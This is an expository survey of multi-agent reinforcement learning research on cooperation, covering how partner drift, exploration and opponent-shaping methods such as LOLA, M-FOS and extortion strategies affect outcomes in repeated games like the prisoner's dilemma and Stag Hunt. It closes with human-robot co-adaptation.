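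A new partner could easily mistake an agent from such a population for a defector. Suppose the agent replaces the partner of an ordinary tit-for-tat player, defects in the first round as it has learned to do, and plays tit-for-tat from then on. The old player retaliates in the second round, just as the newcomer starts to cooperate. The two then take turns defecting, as they would after an accidental defection, although each would cooperate steadily with a partner that always cooperates after the first round.

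## Partners that keep learning and exploring

Many of the agents described so far learned alongside partners that were also learning. Whenever one player updates its policy, the game changes slightly for the others, whose value estimates are still based on the old policy. Learning players also try random actions, which can disrupt their partners too. Even so, two learners sometimes end up cooperating reliably.

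### Records of a partner that has since improved

In the Stag Hunt from earlier, hunting a hare earns 2 points. Hunting a stag earns 4 points if the partner also hunts a stag, and nothing otherwise. Suppose that early in training the partner hunts a stag 25% of the time. Hunting a stag then earns the agent 1 point on average, so it learns to hunt hares. Later the partner learns to hunt a stag 90% of the time, which raises the average to 3.6 points.

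A Q-learner that moves its estimate of a stag hunt's value 10% of the way towards each new result needs about five stag hunts to raise that estimate from 1 to above 2. But it hunts stags only when it explores, because it still values hares more highly. Meanwhile the partner hunts stags, usually earns nothing, and may go back to hares before the agent learns to prefer stags.

The lag can be much longer for a deep Q-network, which learns from a replay buffer of past steps. Suppose the buffer holds 1,000 of the agent's stag hunts, 800 from the early period and 200 from the later one.

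| Records used | Partner brought a stag | Estimated value of hunting a stag | Better choice on this estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 early | 25% | 1.0 | Hare |
| 200 recent | 90% | 3.6 | Stag |
| All 1,000 | 38% | 1.52 | Hare |

If the agent learns from all the records equally, it will keep preferring hares until about 39% of them are recent.

Some researchers have discarded old records or stopped using a buffer. *A Review of Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes both approaches, along with a method in which all agents learn together from records of the same period. *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) instead keeps the old records and corrects for their age in two ways.

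The first is to weight each record by the probability of the partner's action now, divided by its probability when the record was made. In the example, an early record with a stag gets a weight of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and one with a hare gets 0.1/0.75 = 0.13. The weighted average gives the correct value of 3.6 points. Because a few very large weights can make learning erratic, Foerster and colleagues capped them at 2, which would lower the estimate here to about 3.4.

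The second is to label each record with the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time, and to give the network these two numbers as extra inputs. The network can then learn that a stag was worth 1 point early on and is worth 3.6 now. It can still use the old records to learn things that haven't changed, such as how to move.

Foerster and colleagues tested both methods in StarCraft battles with three or five marines on each side, using a separate agent to control each marine on the team. Agents trained without a buffer did worst, so even stale records helped. For networks without memory, the labels improved results dramatically and the weights only slightly. For recurrent networks, neither method helped in the smaller battle. These networks could already estimate roughly how old a record was from their allies' movements, which were more random early in training. Foerster and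 colleagues could predict the exploration rate fairly well from the networks' hidden state alone.

### Drift, noise and experiments

Labels help with partner drift, where newer evidence corrects old evidence that has become wrong, but not with a partner's random exploration. If a partner intends to hunt stag but takes the wrong action 10% of the time, hunting stag earns 3.6 points on average for as long as the partner explores this way, and newer records don't change that.

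This noise grows with the size of the team. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the chance that at least one of n agents explores as

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

where ε is each agent's exploration rate. Suppose a stag hunt needs the agent and four partners, and each partner wrongly brings a hare with probability ε. At ε = 0.16, at least one partner spoils the hunt about half the time, so hares become the better choice. With a single partner, ε would have to reach 0.5. An agent that trains with a large, noisy team may therefore learn to avoid a form of cooperation that would pay once everybody stopped exploring.

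The agent's own exploration can change its partner's behavior. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that other agents may adapt too abruptly to exploratory actions. For instance, if the agent hunts a hare as an experiment while its partner hunts a stag, the partner earns nothing and becomes less likely to hunt a stag next time. The agent may then conclude that hares are better, although its own experiment caused the partner's change.

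An experiment could separate these causes by freezing the partner's policy while leaving its exploration on, and then letting the partner learn with its exploration off. Turning off only the agent's exploration would show how much that exploration contributes.

### Nine hundred agents with one network

Researchers often use parameter sharing, which means training one network on every agent's experience and having all the agents use it. This takes less data than training a separate network for each agent, but every update changes all the partners at once.

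In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (January 2026) put 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid whose opposite edges connected. At every step, each agent played the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and received the average payoff. Two cooperators got 1 each, and two defectors got 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 1 + D and the cooperator got −D, with D between 0.10 and 0.40. A player therefore gained D by defecting, whatever its neighbour did.

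The shared deep Q-network had one hidden layer of 96 units. It received only the agent's last action and those of its four neighbours, so there were just 32 possible inputs. An agent cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_C − Q_D)/τ))

where Q_C and Q_D are the estimated values of cooperating and defecting, and the temperature τ controls exploration. If one action's value is 0.25 higher, the agent picks it 92% of the time at τ = 0.1, 78% at τ = 0.2 and 56% at τ = 1.

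Weng and Lee lowered the temperature steadily over 95,000 training steps and summarised each schedule by B, the average temperature over the first half. They then stopped all learning, set τ to 0.10 and measured cooperation for 5,000 steps, with 30 runs for each setting. Neighbours stayed the same throughout a run, so partners' behaviour changed only through learning and exploration.

More exploration in training led to less cooperation in the test. With D = 0.25, cooperation stayed relatively high up to about B = 0.2 and then declined steadily. Harsher payoffs made the decline worse. Weng and Lee plot most of the cooperation levels without listing them, but they do report the largest D at which more than 55% of actions were cooperative. This limit fell steadily as B rose.

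They then split the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. In this version the limit fell at first but levelled off and partly recovered at high B. But the grouped agents cooperated much less overall, so they had to define the limit by a cooperation rate of 15% instead of 55%.

Weng and Lee also gave the fully shared network the temperature and a measure of training progress as extra inputs, much like Foerster and colleagues' labels. The temperature alone helped a little at low and moderate B but made things worse at high B. The measure of training progress alone helped only in a narrow middle range. With both inputs, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as B increased.

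### Did the shared network cause the collapse?

Weng and Lee argue that one network can't accommodate the conflicting experiences of so many agents, and that exploration worsens the conflict until the network no longer distinguishes situations that call for cooperation from those that call for defection. As evidence, they show that at high B the network's internal representations of the two actions became less distinct and the gap between their estimated values shrank towards zero.

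They also rule out several other explanations. They argue that incentives can't be the cause because cooperation fell even when payoffs stayed fixed. Value estimates stayed bounded, which is evidence against unstable training. The same decline appeared with up to 2,500 agents and with different layer sizes, buffer sizes, discount factors, loss functions and optimisers.

The argument against unstable training as the cause is convincing, but the argument against incentives is weaker. Even when payoffs are fixed, an agent's best response depends on how its neighbours behave. If they act more randomly, its cooperation has less influence on what they do next, while defecting still gains D immediately.

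The comparison with groups doesn't isolate the effect of sharing either. The grouped agents cooperated much less, whereas they should have cooperated more if sharing were the main obstacle to cooperation. Sharing may make cooperation more sensitive to exploration, but the grouped agents also had less cooperation to lose. Each group's network learned from a tenth of the agents, and only about a tenth of an agent's neighbours shared its network. Weng and Lee did not test fully separate learners.

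The network was also probably large enough, since 96 hidden units are enough to assign any values to 32 inputs. A better test would replace the network with a shared table of 64 values, one for each input and action. Learning about one situation then couldn't change the values for another. If cooperation still collapsed, interference within the network couldn't be the cause.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) comes close to this test with two players that share a Q-table. The players learned to cooperate when exploration was low, but never when each took its less-preferred action 20% of the time. So exploration can prevent cooperation without any interference inside a network, although the exploration rate here stayed constant throughout learning.

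The shrinking value gap is better evidence for Weng and Lee's account. An agent that had correctly learned that its neighbours ignore its moves would value defecting above cooperating by exactly D, so with D = 0.25 the gap should be 0.25, not near zero. But agents with a gap near zero would cooperate about half the time, which looks more like indifference than a preference for defection.

Weng and Lee tried to check what the agents preferred without random moves. They describe setting the temperature, τ, to 1 so that the agents would always pick the higher-valued action. But in their formula, τ = 1 makes choices more random than the usual 0.10, so if they ran the check as described, it can't show what the agents preferred without random moves.

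The extra inputs are the strongest sign that missing information matters, but it isn't clear how they help. They can't have helped much by separating old records from new ones, because the buffer held only the last 100 steps of 900 agents (90,000 records), and the temperature barely changes in that time. Weng and Lee suggest instead that the same observation, such as four cooperating neighbours, can mean different things at different stages of training.

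The abstract and results also differ on how the choice of neighbours affected cooperation. According to the abstract, random networks eliminate cooperation. But in the results, agents with four randomly chosen neighbours behaved almost exactly like those on the grid. Cooperation was low throughout only in small-world networks, which add some long-range connections.

### Two learners that end up cooperating

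Sharing a table of value estimates can even help players start to cooperate. In Bertrand and colleagues' simplest case, both players begin by always defecting, and their initial estimate for cooperation is higher than the true value of mutual defection. As they keep defecting, their estimate for defection falls until it is lower than the one for cooperation. Because they use the same table, both switch in the same round, and neither cooperates alone.

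Bertrand and colleagues prove that, without exploration and from certain starting values, the players eventually learn Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates only after both players have made the same move. With a little exploration and a small learning rate, the players are very likely to reach a cooperative policy. A deep Q-network that played against itself also learned Pavlov, after about 6,000 iterations. Its exploration rate fell from 50% to 1%, so players can learn to cooperate even with a shared network and heavy early exploration.

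Pavlov is stable only if the players care enough about the future. If T is the payoff for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, the discount factor must satisfy

γ > (T − R) / (R − P)

A player that defects once against Pavlov gains T − R. Both players defect in the next round, so the original defector loses R − P, and then they cooperate again. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the discounted loss would outweigh the gain only if γ exceeded 1, which is impossible. In Weng and Lee's game, the same condition for two players requires only that γ exceed D, and they used γ = 0.99.

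Players can learn this without sharing a table. In *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ding, Zheng and colleagues gave each player its own table and averaged the results of 50 runs. Their game has the same payoffs as Weng and Lee's when D = 0.2, and the players explored 10% of the time at first and 1% after that. With a low learning rate α and a high discount factor, both players learned to act like Pavlov and mostly cooperated. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, they always defected.

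A single accident shows why a high learning rate is dangerous. With γ = 0.9, a Pavlov player that has just cooperated with its partner values cooperating again at 10 points and defecting at 9.3. If it cooperates and the partner defects by accident, this round and its consequences are worth only 7.9. The estimate for cooperating falls to

10 − 2.1α

If α is above one third, the new estimate is less than 9.3, so the player now prefers to defect. With α = 0.1, this change would take four such accidents in a row. Once the player prefers to defect, it can correct the estimate only when it next happens to cooperate in the same situation.

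Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) also found, in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, that concern for future rewards, low exploration and a small learning rate favour cooperation between separate learners. According to Bertrand and colleagues' summary, such learners keep changing strategy but play mostly Pavlov on average.

Players that don't remember the last round can't make cooperation depend on what their partner did. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), each player keeps only one value for cooperating and one for defecting. More exploration or a higher learning rate lets the players escape mutual defection, but also makes cooperation short-lived. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), players end up always defecting when they follow the gradient of their own reward without accounting for their partner's learning.

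### When only the partner goes on learning

In these prisoner's dilemma experiments, the players either all kept learning or all stopped. After deployment, an agent's weights are usually fixed while its partner may still be learning. The partner then learns against a stable policy, but the agent can't update its value estimates when the partner changes.

Suppose two players have learned Pavlov and one of them stops learning. In Ding and colleagues' game with γ = 0.9, the player still learning does best by cooperating, so further learning gives it no reason to defect. If the payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, it would do better by defecting in every round. The fixed Pavlov player would then alternate between cooperating and defecting, and its average would fall from 3 points a round to 0.5. An agent that knew its partner always defected would defect too and earn 1 point a round.

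In a test closer to this situation, Lerer and Peysakhovich paired a new learner with a fixed amTFT agent, and the learner came to cooperate. Stable cooperation between two learners is weaker evidence because each could still adjust when the other changed.

Foerster and colleagues' methods also offer little help with such a partner. The weights require the partner's action probabilities, which a designer knows only when training all the agents. The labels describe the stage of the agent's own training, so once that training ends they don't indicate how much a new partner has learned. A recurrent network that has learned to judge its allies' progress from their moves could still judge a new partner's progress, but only if that partner's early mistakes resemble those in its training.

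## Agents trained to influence how a partner learns

A naive learner improves its own policy as if its partner's policy were fixed. But if the partner is also learning, the agent's behaviour partly determines what the partner learns next. Instead of only adapting to each change, an agent can choose its behaviour to steer the partner's learning, which researchers call shaping. Shaping can produce cooperation between two agents that would otherwise defect, but it can also let one agent take most of the reward. It depends on assumptions about how the partner learns.

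### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the agent's and the partner's policies, and V₁ and V₂ the returns they can expect. A naive learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). LOLA evaluates the agent's policy after the partner's next learning step:

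V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), with Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the partner's weights, and η is the size of the partner's step. If the step is small, the objective is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

The second part, the first-order term, is the partner's predicted step multiplied by what such a change is worth to the agent. The agent can influence this term because the partner's step depends on θ₁. LOLA therefore moves θ₁ in the direction

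∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

A prisoner's dilemma with one weight per player shows the effect. The payoffs are again 5, 3, 1 and 0. The partner cooperates with probability p in every round. The agent cooperates with probability x if the partner has just cooperated, and otherwise defects. In a long game their average rewards per round are

V₁ = 1 + 4p − xp − xp²

V₂ = 1 − p + 4xp − xp²

At x = p = 0.5, raising x lowers the agent's reward (the slope of V₁ with respect to x is −0.75), so a naive learner would cooperate less. But the slope of V₁ with respect to p is 3, so the agent would benefit if its partner cooperated more. Raising x makes cooperation more attractive to the partner, because the slope that the partner follows rises by three times the increase in x. LOLA's total slope is therefore −0.75 + 3 × 3 × η. If η is above one twelfth, this slope is positive and the agent learns to reward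 cooperation.

To calculate this, LOLA needs the partner's weights, payoffs, learning rule and step size. *COLA* (2022) notes that the assumed step size may differ from the real one. The assumed learning rule is also wrong whenever two LOLA agents meet, since each treats the other as a naive learner. If the partner in the example has stopped learning, the true η is zero. An agent that still assumes η = 0.2 will keep raising x, which lowers its own reward without influencing what the partner learns.

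Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. With exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly played tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent learned alongside a naive learner, both did better than agents in the naive pairs, but the LOLA agent gained more, with −1.28 to its partner's −1.54.

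In the Coin Game, where the policies were recurrent networks, about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When the LOLA agents had to estimate each other's weights from observed actions, the figure fell to about 60%. In the experiments where agents learned from sampled games, both players updated their policies only between episodes, so these experiments tested partner drift but not a change during play.

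### Shaping over many episodes

LOLA accounts for only a short stretch of the partner's future learning. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduces M-FOS, which trains an agent over a long stretch of that learning. M-FOS treats each episode as one move in a larger game. The agent chooses a policy for the episode, both players play, and the partner learns from the result. The agent's reward for the move is its return in that episode, and it tries to maximise its total return over all episodes (100 in the prisoner's dilemma).

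Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this larger game, so M-FOS doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning rule and can learn from the rule's results during training. In small games, though, it observes the partner's current policy before it picks its own.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies this design. Its agent, SHAPER, is a single recurrent network that keeps its hidden state between episodes. This state can hold evidence of how the partner's behaviour has been changing, so SHAPER doesn't have to see the partner's policy.

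*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) introduced COALA-PG, which also uses one network with a long memory. The method corrects an error in how earlier methods credited actions. A learning partner usually plays many games in parallel and updates its policy on all of them together. One action by the agent therefore has only a small effect on the update, but the update affects every later game.

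Suppose that there are 100 parallel games. In one of them, the agent retaliates against a defection, which costs it 1 point. The partner then learns to cooperate slightly more, which earns the agent an extra 0.02 points in each of the 100 games that follow. The retaliation has gained 2 points for a cost of 1. If the agent looked only at the game in which it retaliated, it would see a cost of 1 and a gain of 0.02. COALA-PG credits each action with

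(later reward in this episode of this game) / B + (average reward in later episodes over all B games)

where B is the number of parallel games. In the example, this gives −0.01 + 0.02, so the agent learns to retaliate.

Meulemans and colleagues tested groups that mixed naive learners with shaping agents. The shaping agents cooperated with each other when they learned with COALA-PG, but the whole group defected when the same kind of network learned with M-FOS's rule. Lu and colleagues had achieved cooperation with M-FOS, but they used small tables of probabilities and calculated returns exactly.

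The methods also differ in what they need to know about a partner after training.

| Method | What the agent chooses | Information about the partner |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | A change to its own weights, one partner step ahead | Weights (or an estimate of them), payoffs and learning rule |
| M-FOS | Its policy for the next episode | Current policy in small games, rewards in the Coin Game |
| SHAPER | Each move, with memory of earlier episodes | Only what it has observed |
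| COALA-PG | Each move, with memory of earlier episodes | Only what it has observed |

All four methods make assumptions about the partner. LOLA's assumptions are written into its formula, while the other three methods learn theirs from the partners they train with.

### Extortion

M-FOS, trained with naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, discovered a strategy that Press and Dyson had described in 2012. An extortion policy fixes the relation between the two players' average rewards so that the partner gains by cooperating, but the extorting player gains more. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one such policy cooperates with these probabilities:

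- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after it cooperated and the partner defected
- 7/26 after it defected and the partner cooperated
- 0 after both defected

Over a long game, the extorting player's average reward per round exceeds 1 point by three times as much as the partner's, whatever the partner does. The table shows the average rewards per round with four partners.

| Partner's policy | Extorting player | Partner |
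|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Plays tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Uses the same extortion policy | 1 | 1 |

A partner that learns from its own reward will move towards cooperation, because 1.91 points is better than 1. A constant defector can't be extorted because nothing changes its moves. Tit-for-tat gives both players the same average reward in a long game, so the threefold relation holds only if each gets 1 point.

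A partner switch could therefore lower an extorting agent's score, because its policy was very well suited to the previous partner. If tit-for-tat replaces an always-cooperating partner and the agent keeps its extortion policy, its average eventually falls from 3.73 points a round to 1, though an informed agent could get 3.

Partners that start out cooperative may be the easiest to exploit. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), all the players were large language models, and the partners began with different policies and kept learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, partners that were more cooperative at first had worse final outcomes, because the shaping agents reduced their own cooperation faster against them.

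### How extortion can lead to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues trained agents to shape naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma, and the agents learned extortion. Two fixed extortion policies end in mutual defection, but when two of these agents kept training against each other, their policies became cooperative. Cooperating with an extortionate partner increases an agent's reward, so each agent had a reason to cooperate more.

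Shaping agents trained only with each other stayed in mutual defection, because they never observed a partner learning and so had no evidence that their behaviour could influence one. In a mixed group, an agent gains by moving from defection towards extortion when it plays naive learners, and from extortion towards cooperation when it plays other shaping agents.

Lu and colleagues had already used a training schedule of this sort for M-FOS, pairing the agent only with naive learners at first and then gradually replacing them with another M-FOS agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) states that training with naive learners commonly leads to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other leads to reciprocity.

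LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to the naive learner that each LOLA agent simulates, which starts from the real partner's current weights. After one or a few simulated steps, this learner still plays much like the real partner, which is itself a shaper, so the agent learns about naive learners and shapers at once. After many steps, the simulated learner has moved far from the real partner, and only the incentive to extort remains.

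Their experiment supports this explanation. LOLA agents that looked only a few steps ahead cooperated, while those that looked many steps ahead got low rewards when they played each other. To check that the second group had not just learned to defect, the researchers fixed the policy of one agent that looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The learner ended up cooperating on unfair terms, so the low rewards had come from two agents trying to extort each other. Looking further ahead can therefore make an agent cooperate less well when its partner differs from the one it assumes.

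Meulemans and colleagues also tested COALA-PG in a two-player version of Cleanup. With naive partners, the trained agents cleaned less than their partners and were zapped less often. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because a cleaner river produced more apples. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and zapped each other less.

### When the partner isn't a naive learner

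*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a tournament that tests shaping agents with partners unlike those they trained with. Each pair of agents plays 50 matches of 20 rounds. Policies can change only between matches, although agents with memory can vary their moves within a match. No agent is replaced during the 50 matches.

The preprint's own agent, DUOS, uses a recurrent network as its learned update rule. After each match, the network takes the match history and the agent's payoffs as input, and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent has no access to its partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule. Each series of 50 matches starts from a random policy, so the agent's results come from the update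 rule.

Lee and colleagues first trained this rule with copies of itself (40% of the training weight), naive learners (40%), and partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected (10% each). They then continued training with a mixture of partners that included agents trained to exploit the rule.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half the rounds at first. By the end, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. Over the whole series, DUOS averaged 3.96 points a round and the naive learner 0.90, less than the 1 point it would have got from mutual defection.

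Lee and colleagues then used DUOS's policy from the last match, unchanged, from the first match on. The same naive learners, with the same starting policies, cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds by the end. They had therefore learned to cooperate in the original run from the series of policies that led up to DUOS's final one, which was not enough on its own.

The comparison doesn't show how long their cooperation would last if DUOS stopped adapting. An experiment could freeze DUOS after match 50 and let the naive learner keep learning. If the learner soon returned to defection, that would mean its cooperation depended on DUOS continuing to adapt, and replacing DUOS with another agent would end it too.

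M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only with naive learners. LOLA estimated its partner's policy from observed moves. The table shows average points per round in the prisoner's dilemma. The last column shows each agent's score when playing a copy of itself, rescaled so that the lowest score among the entrants is 0 and the highest is 1.

| Agent | With a naive learner | With M-FOS | With SHAPER | With LOLA | With its own copy (0–1) |
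|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | 3.88 | – | 1.42 | 1.66 | 0.005 |
| SHAPER | 3.53 | 1.35 | – | 1.92 | 0.327 |
| LOLA | 2.90 | 1.53 | 1.77 | – | 0.428 |
| DUOS | 3.96 | 1.73 | 1.93 | 2.58 | 1.000 |

M-FOS and SHAPER earned a combined total of less than 3 points a round, while two cooperators would have earned 6. Some of the difference between the columns is unavoidable, since no agent can exploit a skilled shaper as easily as a naive learner. The tournament did not include an informed agent, so we can't tell how much more could have been earned with each partner.

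Results were even worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head toward each other. Each driver gets 3 points if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 point and the other gets 4. M-FOS averaged 3.91 points with naive learners, which learned to swerve, but 0.06 with SHAPER, because both agents usually went straight. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores among the fully ranked entrants when each played copies of itself.

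In Stag Hunt, by contrast, M-FOS and SHAPER had the best scores when playing against copies of themselves. Mutual cooperation is the best outcome for each player in that game, so an agent trained with naive learners gains nothing by learning to exploit them.

M-FOS's training partners seem to matter more than its architecture. Lee and colleagues trained another version of M-FOS on the schedule that moves from naive learners to another M-FOS agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of these agents were close to mutual cooperation from the first match and averaged 2.99 points a round. But each agent played the partner it had trained with, so the pairs may have relied on a shared convention. DUOS also cooperated with versions of itself from other training runs.

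DUOS had the highest average score over all five games, but it didn't necessarily shape its partners in all of them. In the Coin Game, its update rule was almost identical to ordinary policy-gradient learning, and it came third of five. In Chicken and Stag Hunt, Lee and colleagues used the rule they had trained in the prisoner's dilemma. The naive learner in the small games also took larger learning steps than any in DUOS's training, so DUOS worked despite at least one wrong assumption about its partner.

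### Results that did not reproduce

Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues checked whether their versions of the earlier methods matched the published results. Two didn't match, so they didn't take part. Both methods steer the partner using estimates of how much it values different actions, without predicting its learning step.

One of them, Advantage Alignment, changes how an agent values an action. As *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, for two players it is

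A₁(t) + βγ × (discounted sum of A₁ before t) × A₂(t)

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected the actions at a given step are for the agent and for its partner, and β sets the strength of the effect. The formula produces a kind of reciprocity, in which the agent gains by helping its partner if things have recently gone better than expected for the agent, and by harming its partner if they have gone worse.

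Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the published prisoner's dilemma policy in any of six runs. The original code for that experiment wasn't available and the paper didn't list the payoffs, so they tried two sets of payoffs, with three runs each. The other method, *LOQA* (2024), matched its published result in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code's settings.

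These checks suggest that the cooperation is sensitive to details of training, but they are too small to show that the original results were wrong. A difference in an unpublished setting could explain the failures with Advantage Alignment, and three runs are too few to estimate reliably how often a method works.

Some of the participating methods also had problems. SHAPER fell slightly short of its target in the prisoner's dilemma. COALA-PG had no released code, and the reconstruction learned to shape naive learners but failed to reproduce the training in mixed groups. Lee and colleagues therefore entered a version trained only with naive learners, and it came last in the prisoner's dilemma. That result is weak evidence about the original method, because Meulemans and colleagues had found that mixed training was necessary for cooperation.

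### Learning about the partner within an episode

All the methods described so far treat the partner's learning in some special way. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning can have the same effect if the agents have memory and varied partners.

The agents play 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and use a GRU that reads the whole history of the episode. Each agent plays another learning agent in half of its training episodes and a fixed strategy in the other half. Each fixed strategy is defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has.

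Weis and colleagues used two learning algorithms, A2C and PPI. A2C is a standard policy-gradient method. PPI trains a network to predict the next action, observation and reward. It then uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that did well in the simulation. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms.

The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the fixed strategies. They also learned to defect when the researchers kept the fixed strategies but told each agent who its partner was, by giving it either the partner's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner.

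The proposed explanation has three steps, and Weis and colleagues tested each one separately:

1. *Varied partners teach an agent to adapt during an episode.* An agent trained only with the random strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy from its moves and to approach the best response within the 100 rounds.
2. *Another agent can extort an agent that adapts.* The researchers froze the first agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to make it cooperate on unfair terms.
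3. *Two extorting agents push each other towards cooperation.* When two agents from the second step trained together, each made the other more cooperative within episodes, and their weight updates reinforced the change.

The second step works because the frozen agent's moves still change with its context, even though it no longer learns in the usual sense. If its partner plays the extortion policy from the earlier example, the agent can infer from that context that its own cooperation leads to more cooperation in return. Cooperating will bring it 1.91 points a round and defecting only 1, so it cooperates, while its partner gets 3.73. This correct response to its partner's policy makes the agent predictable enough to extort. A shaper could not influence an agent that ignored its partner and always defected.

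The agent adapts to its partner during an episode, as a naive learner would, while its weight updates over many episodes train it to exploit partners that adapt.

The third step was less reliable with A2C. When pairs of extorting agents trained only with each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later collapsed into mutual defection. A2C agents did reach cooperation in the mixed training, where half the episodes were still with fixed strategies.

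The experiment in which agents knew their partner's identity fits the explanation, because these agents didn't need to learn from their partner's moves. But knowing the identity also lets an agent learn unrelated policies for fixed strategies and for other learners. Its games with varied partners then might not affect how it treats a learner, so this experiment may largely repeat the one without fixed strategies. Giving the agent only the five probabilities, in a form that doesn't reveal whether the partner is a learner, could separate the two effects. The probabilities would be approximate for a learner, because its policy depends on more than the last round.

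### Would these agents cope with a new partner halfway through?

In the experiments by Weis and colleagues, each episode begins with an empty context and keeps the same partner to the end. The tests show that an agent can work out an unfamiliar partner's strategy from that partner's moves, but they do not show whether it can abandon that conclusion when the partner changes during an episode.

An agent doesn't learn to discount old evidence in the games with fixed strategies. Training with another learning agent gives it some practice in following a partner that changes during an episode, but those changes are mostly responses to the agent's own moves. When an unfamiliar partner takes over, the change is unrelated to what the agent just did.

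An agent that shapes how its partner learns could end up defecting against a replacement it hasn't shaped, a problem that ordinary adaptation doesn't have. Meulemans and colleagues found that COALA-PG agents cooperated with naive learners early on and exploited them towards the end, once the learners had become cooperative. By then the agent has spent many rounds preparing its partner. A new partner arriving at that stage hasn't been prepared, and if it reciprocates, it will retaliate when the agent defects.

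Clearing the agent's context when a tit-for-tat newcomer arrives would test whether its memory of the old partner hinders recovery. If the agent recovered no faster than one that kept its context, that memory would not be the obstacle.

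## Human partners who adapt during play

People change in ways that simulated partners usually don't. They learn the game as they play, form expectations about what the agent will do, and change strategy in response. They may also take over part of the agent's job when the agent isn't doing it. In a game of tag in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022), some players kept reversing direction to throw off the agent chasing them, while others moved steadily away from where it had last been. No one had given the players a learning rule or schedule that the agent could have known in advance.

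### What a recorded model of a person leaves out

The fixed model of human play that Carroll and colleagues used as a training partner doesn't change its mind after several failures.

Suppose two cooks play 20 rounds and earn points only if they choose the same recipe. A tomato salad earns 2 points and a lettuce salad earns 3. One cook starts with tomato, but the other always chooses lettuce, so the first switches to lettuce after four failed rounds. A recording of the first five rounds would show the first cook choosing tomato 80% of the time. A model trained on that recording to imitate the first cook, but unable to remember earlier rounds, will choose tomato 80% of the time however long the game lasts.

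| Agent's choice in all 20 rounds | Points with the person | Average points with the recorded model |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 40 | 32 |
| Lettuce | 48 | 12 |

An agent trained with the model therefore learns to make tomato salad, although it would earn more reward with the real person by persisting with lettuce.

A memory of earlier rounds would let the model imitate a person's change of mind, but only if the recordings used for training contained such changes. Recordings of two people playing together also don't show how either would respond to an agent with unusual habits.

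### When should the robot insist?

*Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation* (Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2016) models a person's willingness to change as the probability, α, that they will adopt the robot's strategy when it differs from their own. The robot's best action depends on α.

Take the two salads again, with n rounds left, including the current one. The person is making tomato. If the robot makes tomato too, it earns 2 points now. If it insists on lettuce, it earns nothing now, but with probability α the person switches, and each of the remaining n − 1 rounds is then worth 1 point more. Insisting is worthwhile if

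α(n − 1) > 2

With ten rounds left, α must be above 2/9, or about 22%. The table shows the robot's average total over those ten rounds.

| α | Makes tomato throughout | Insists once, then follows the person | Insists throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 18.9 | 10.5 |
| 25% | 20 | 20.25 | 18.7 |
| 50% | 20 | 22.5 | 24.0 |

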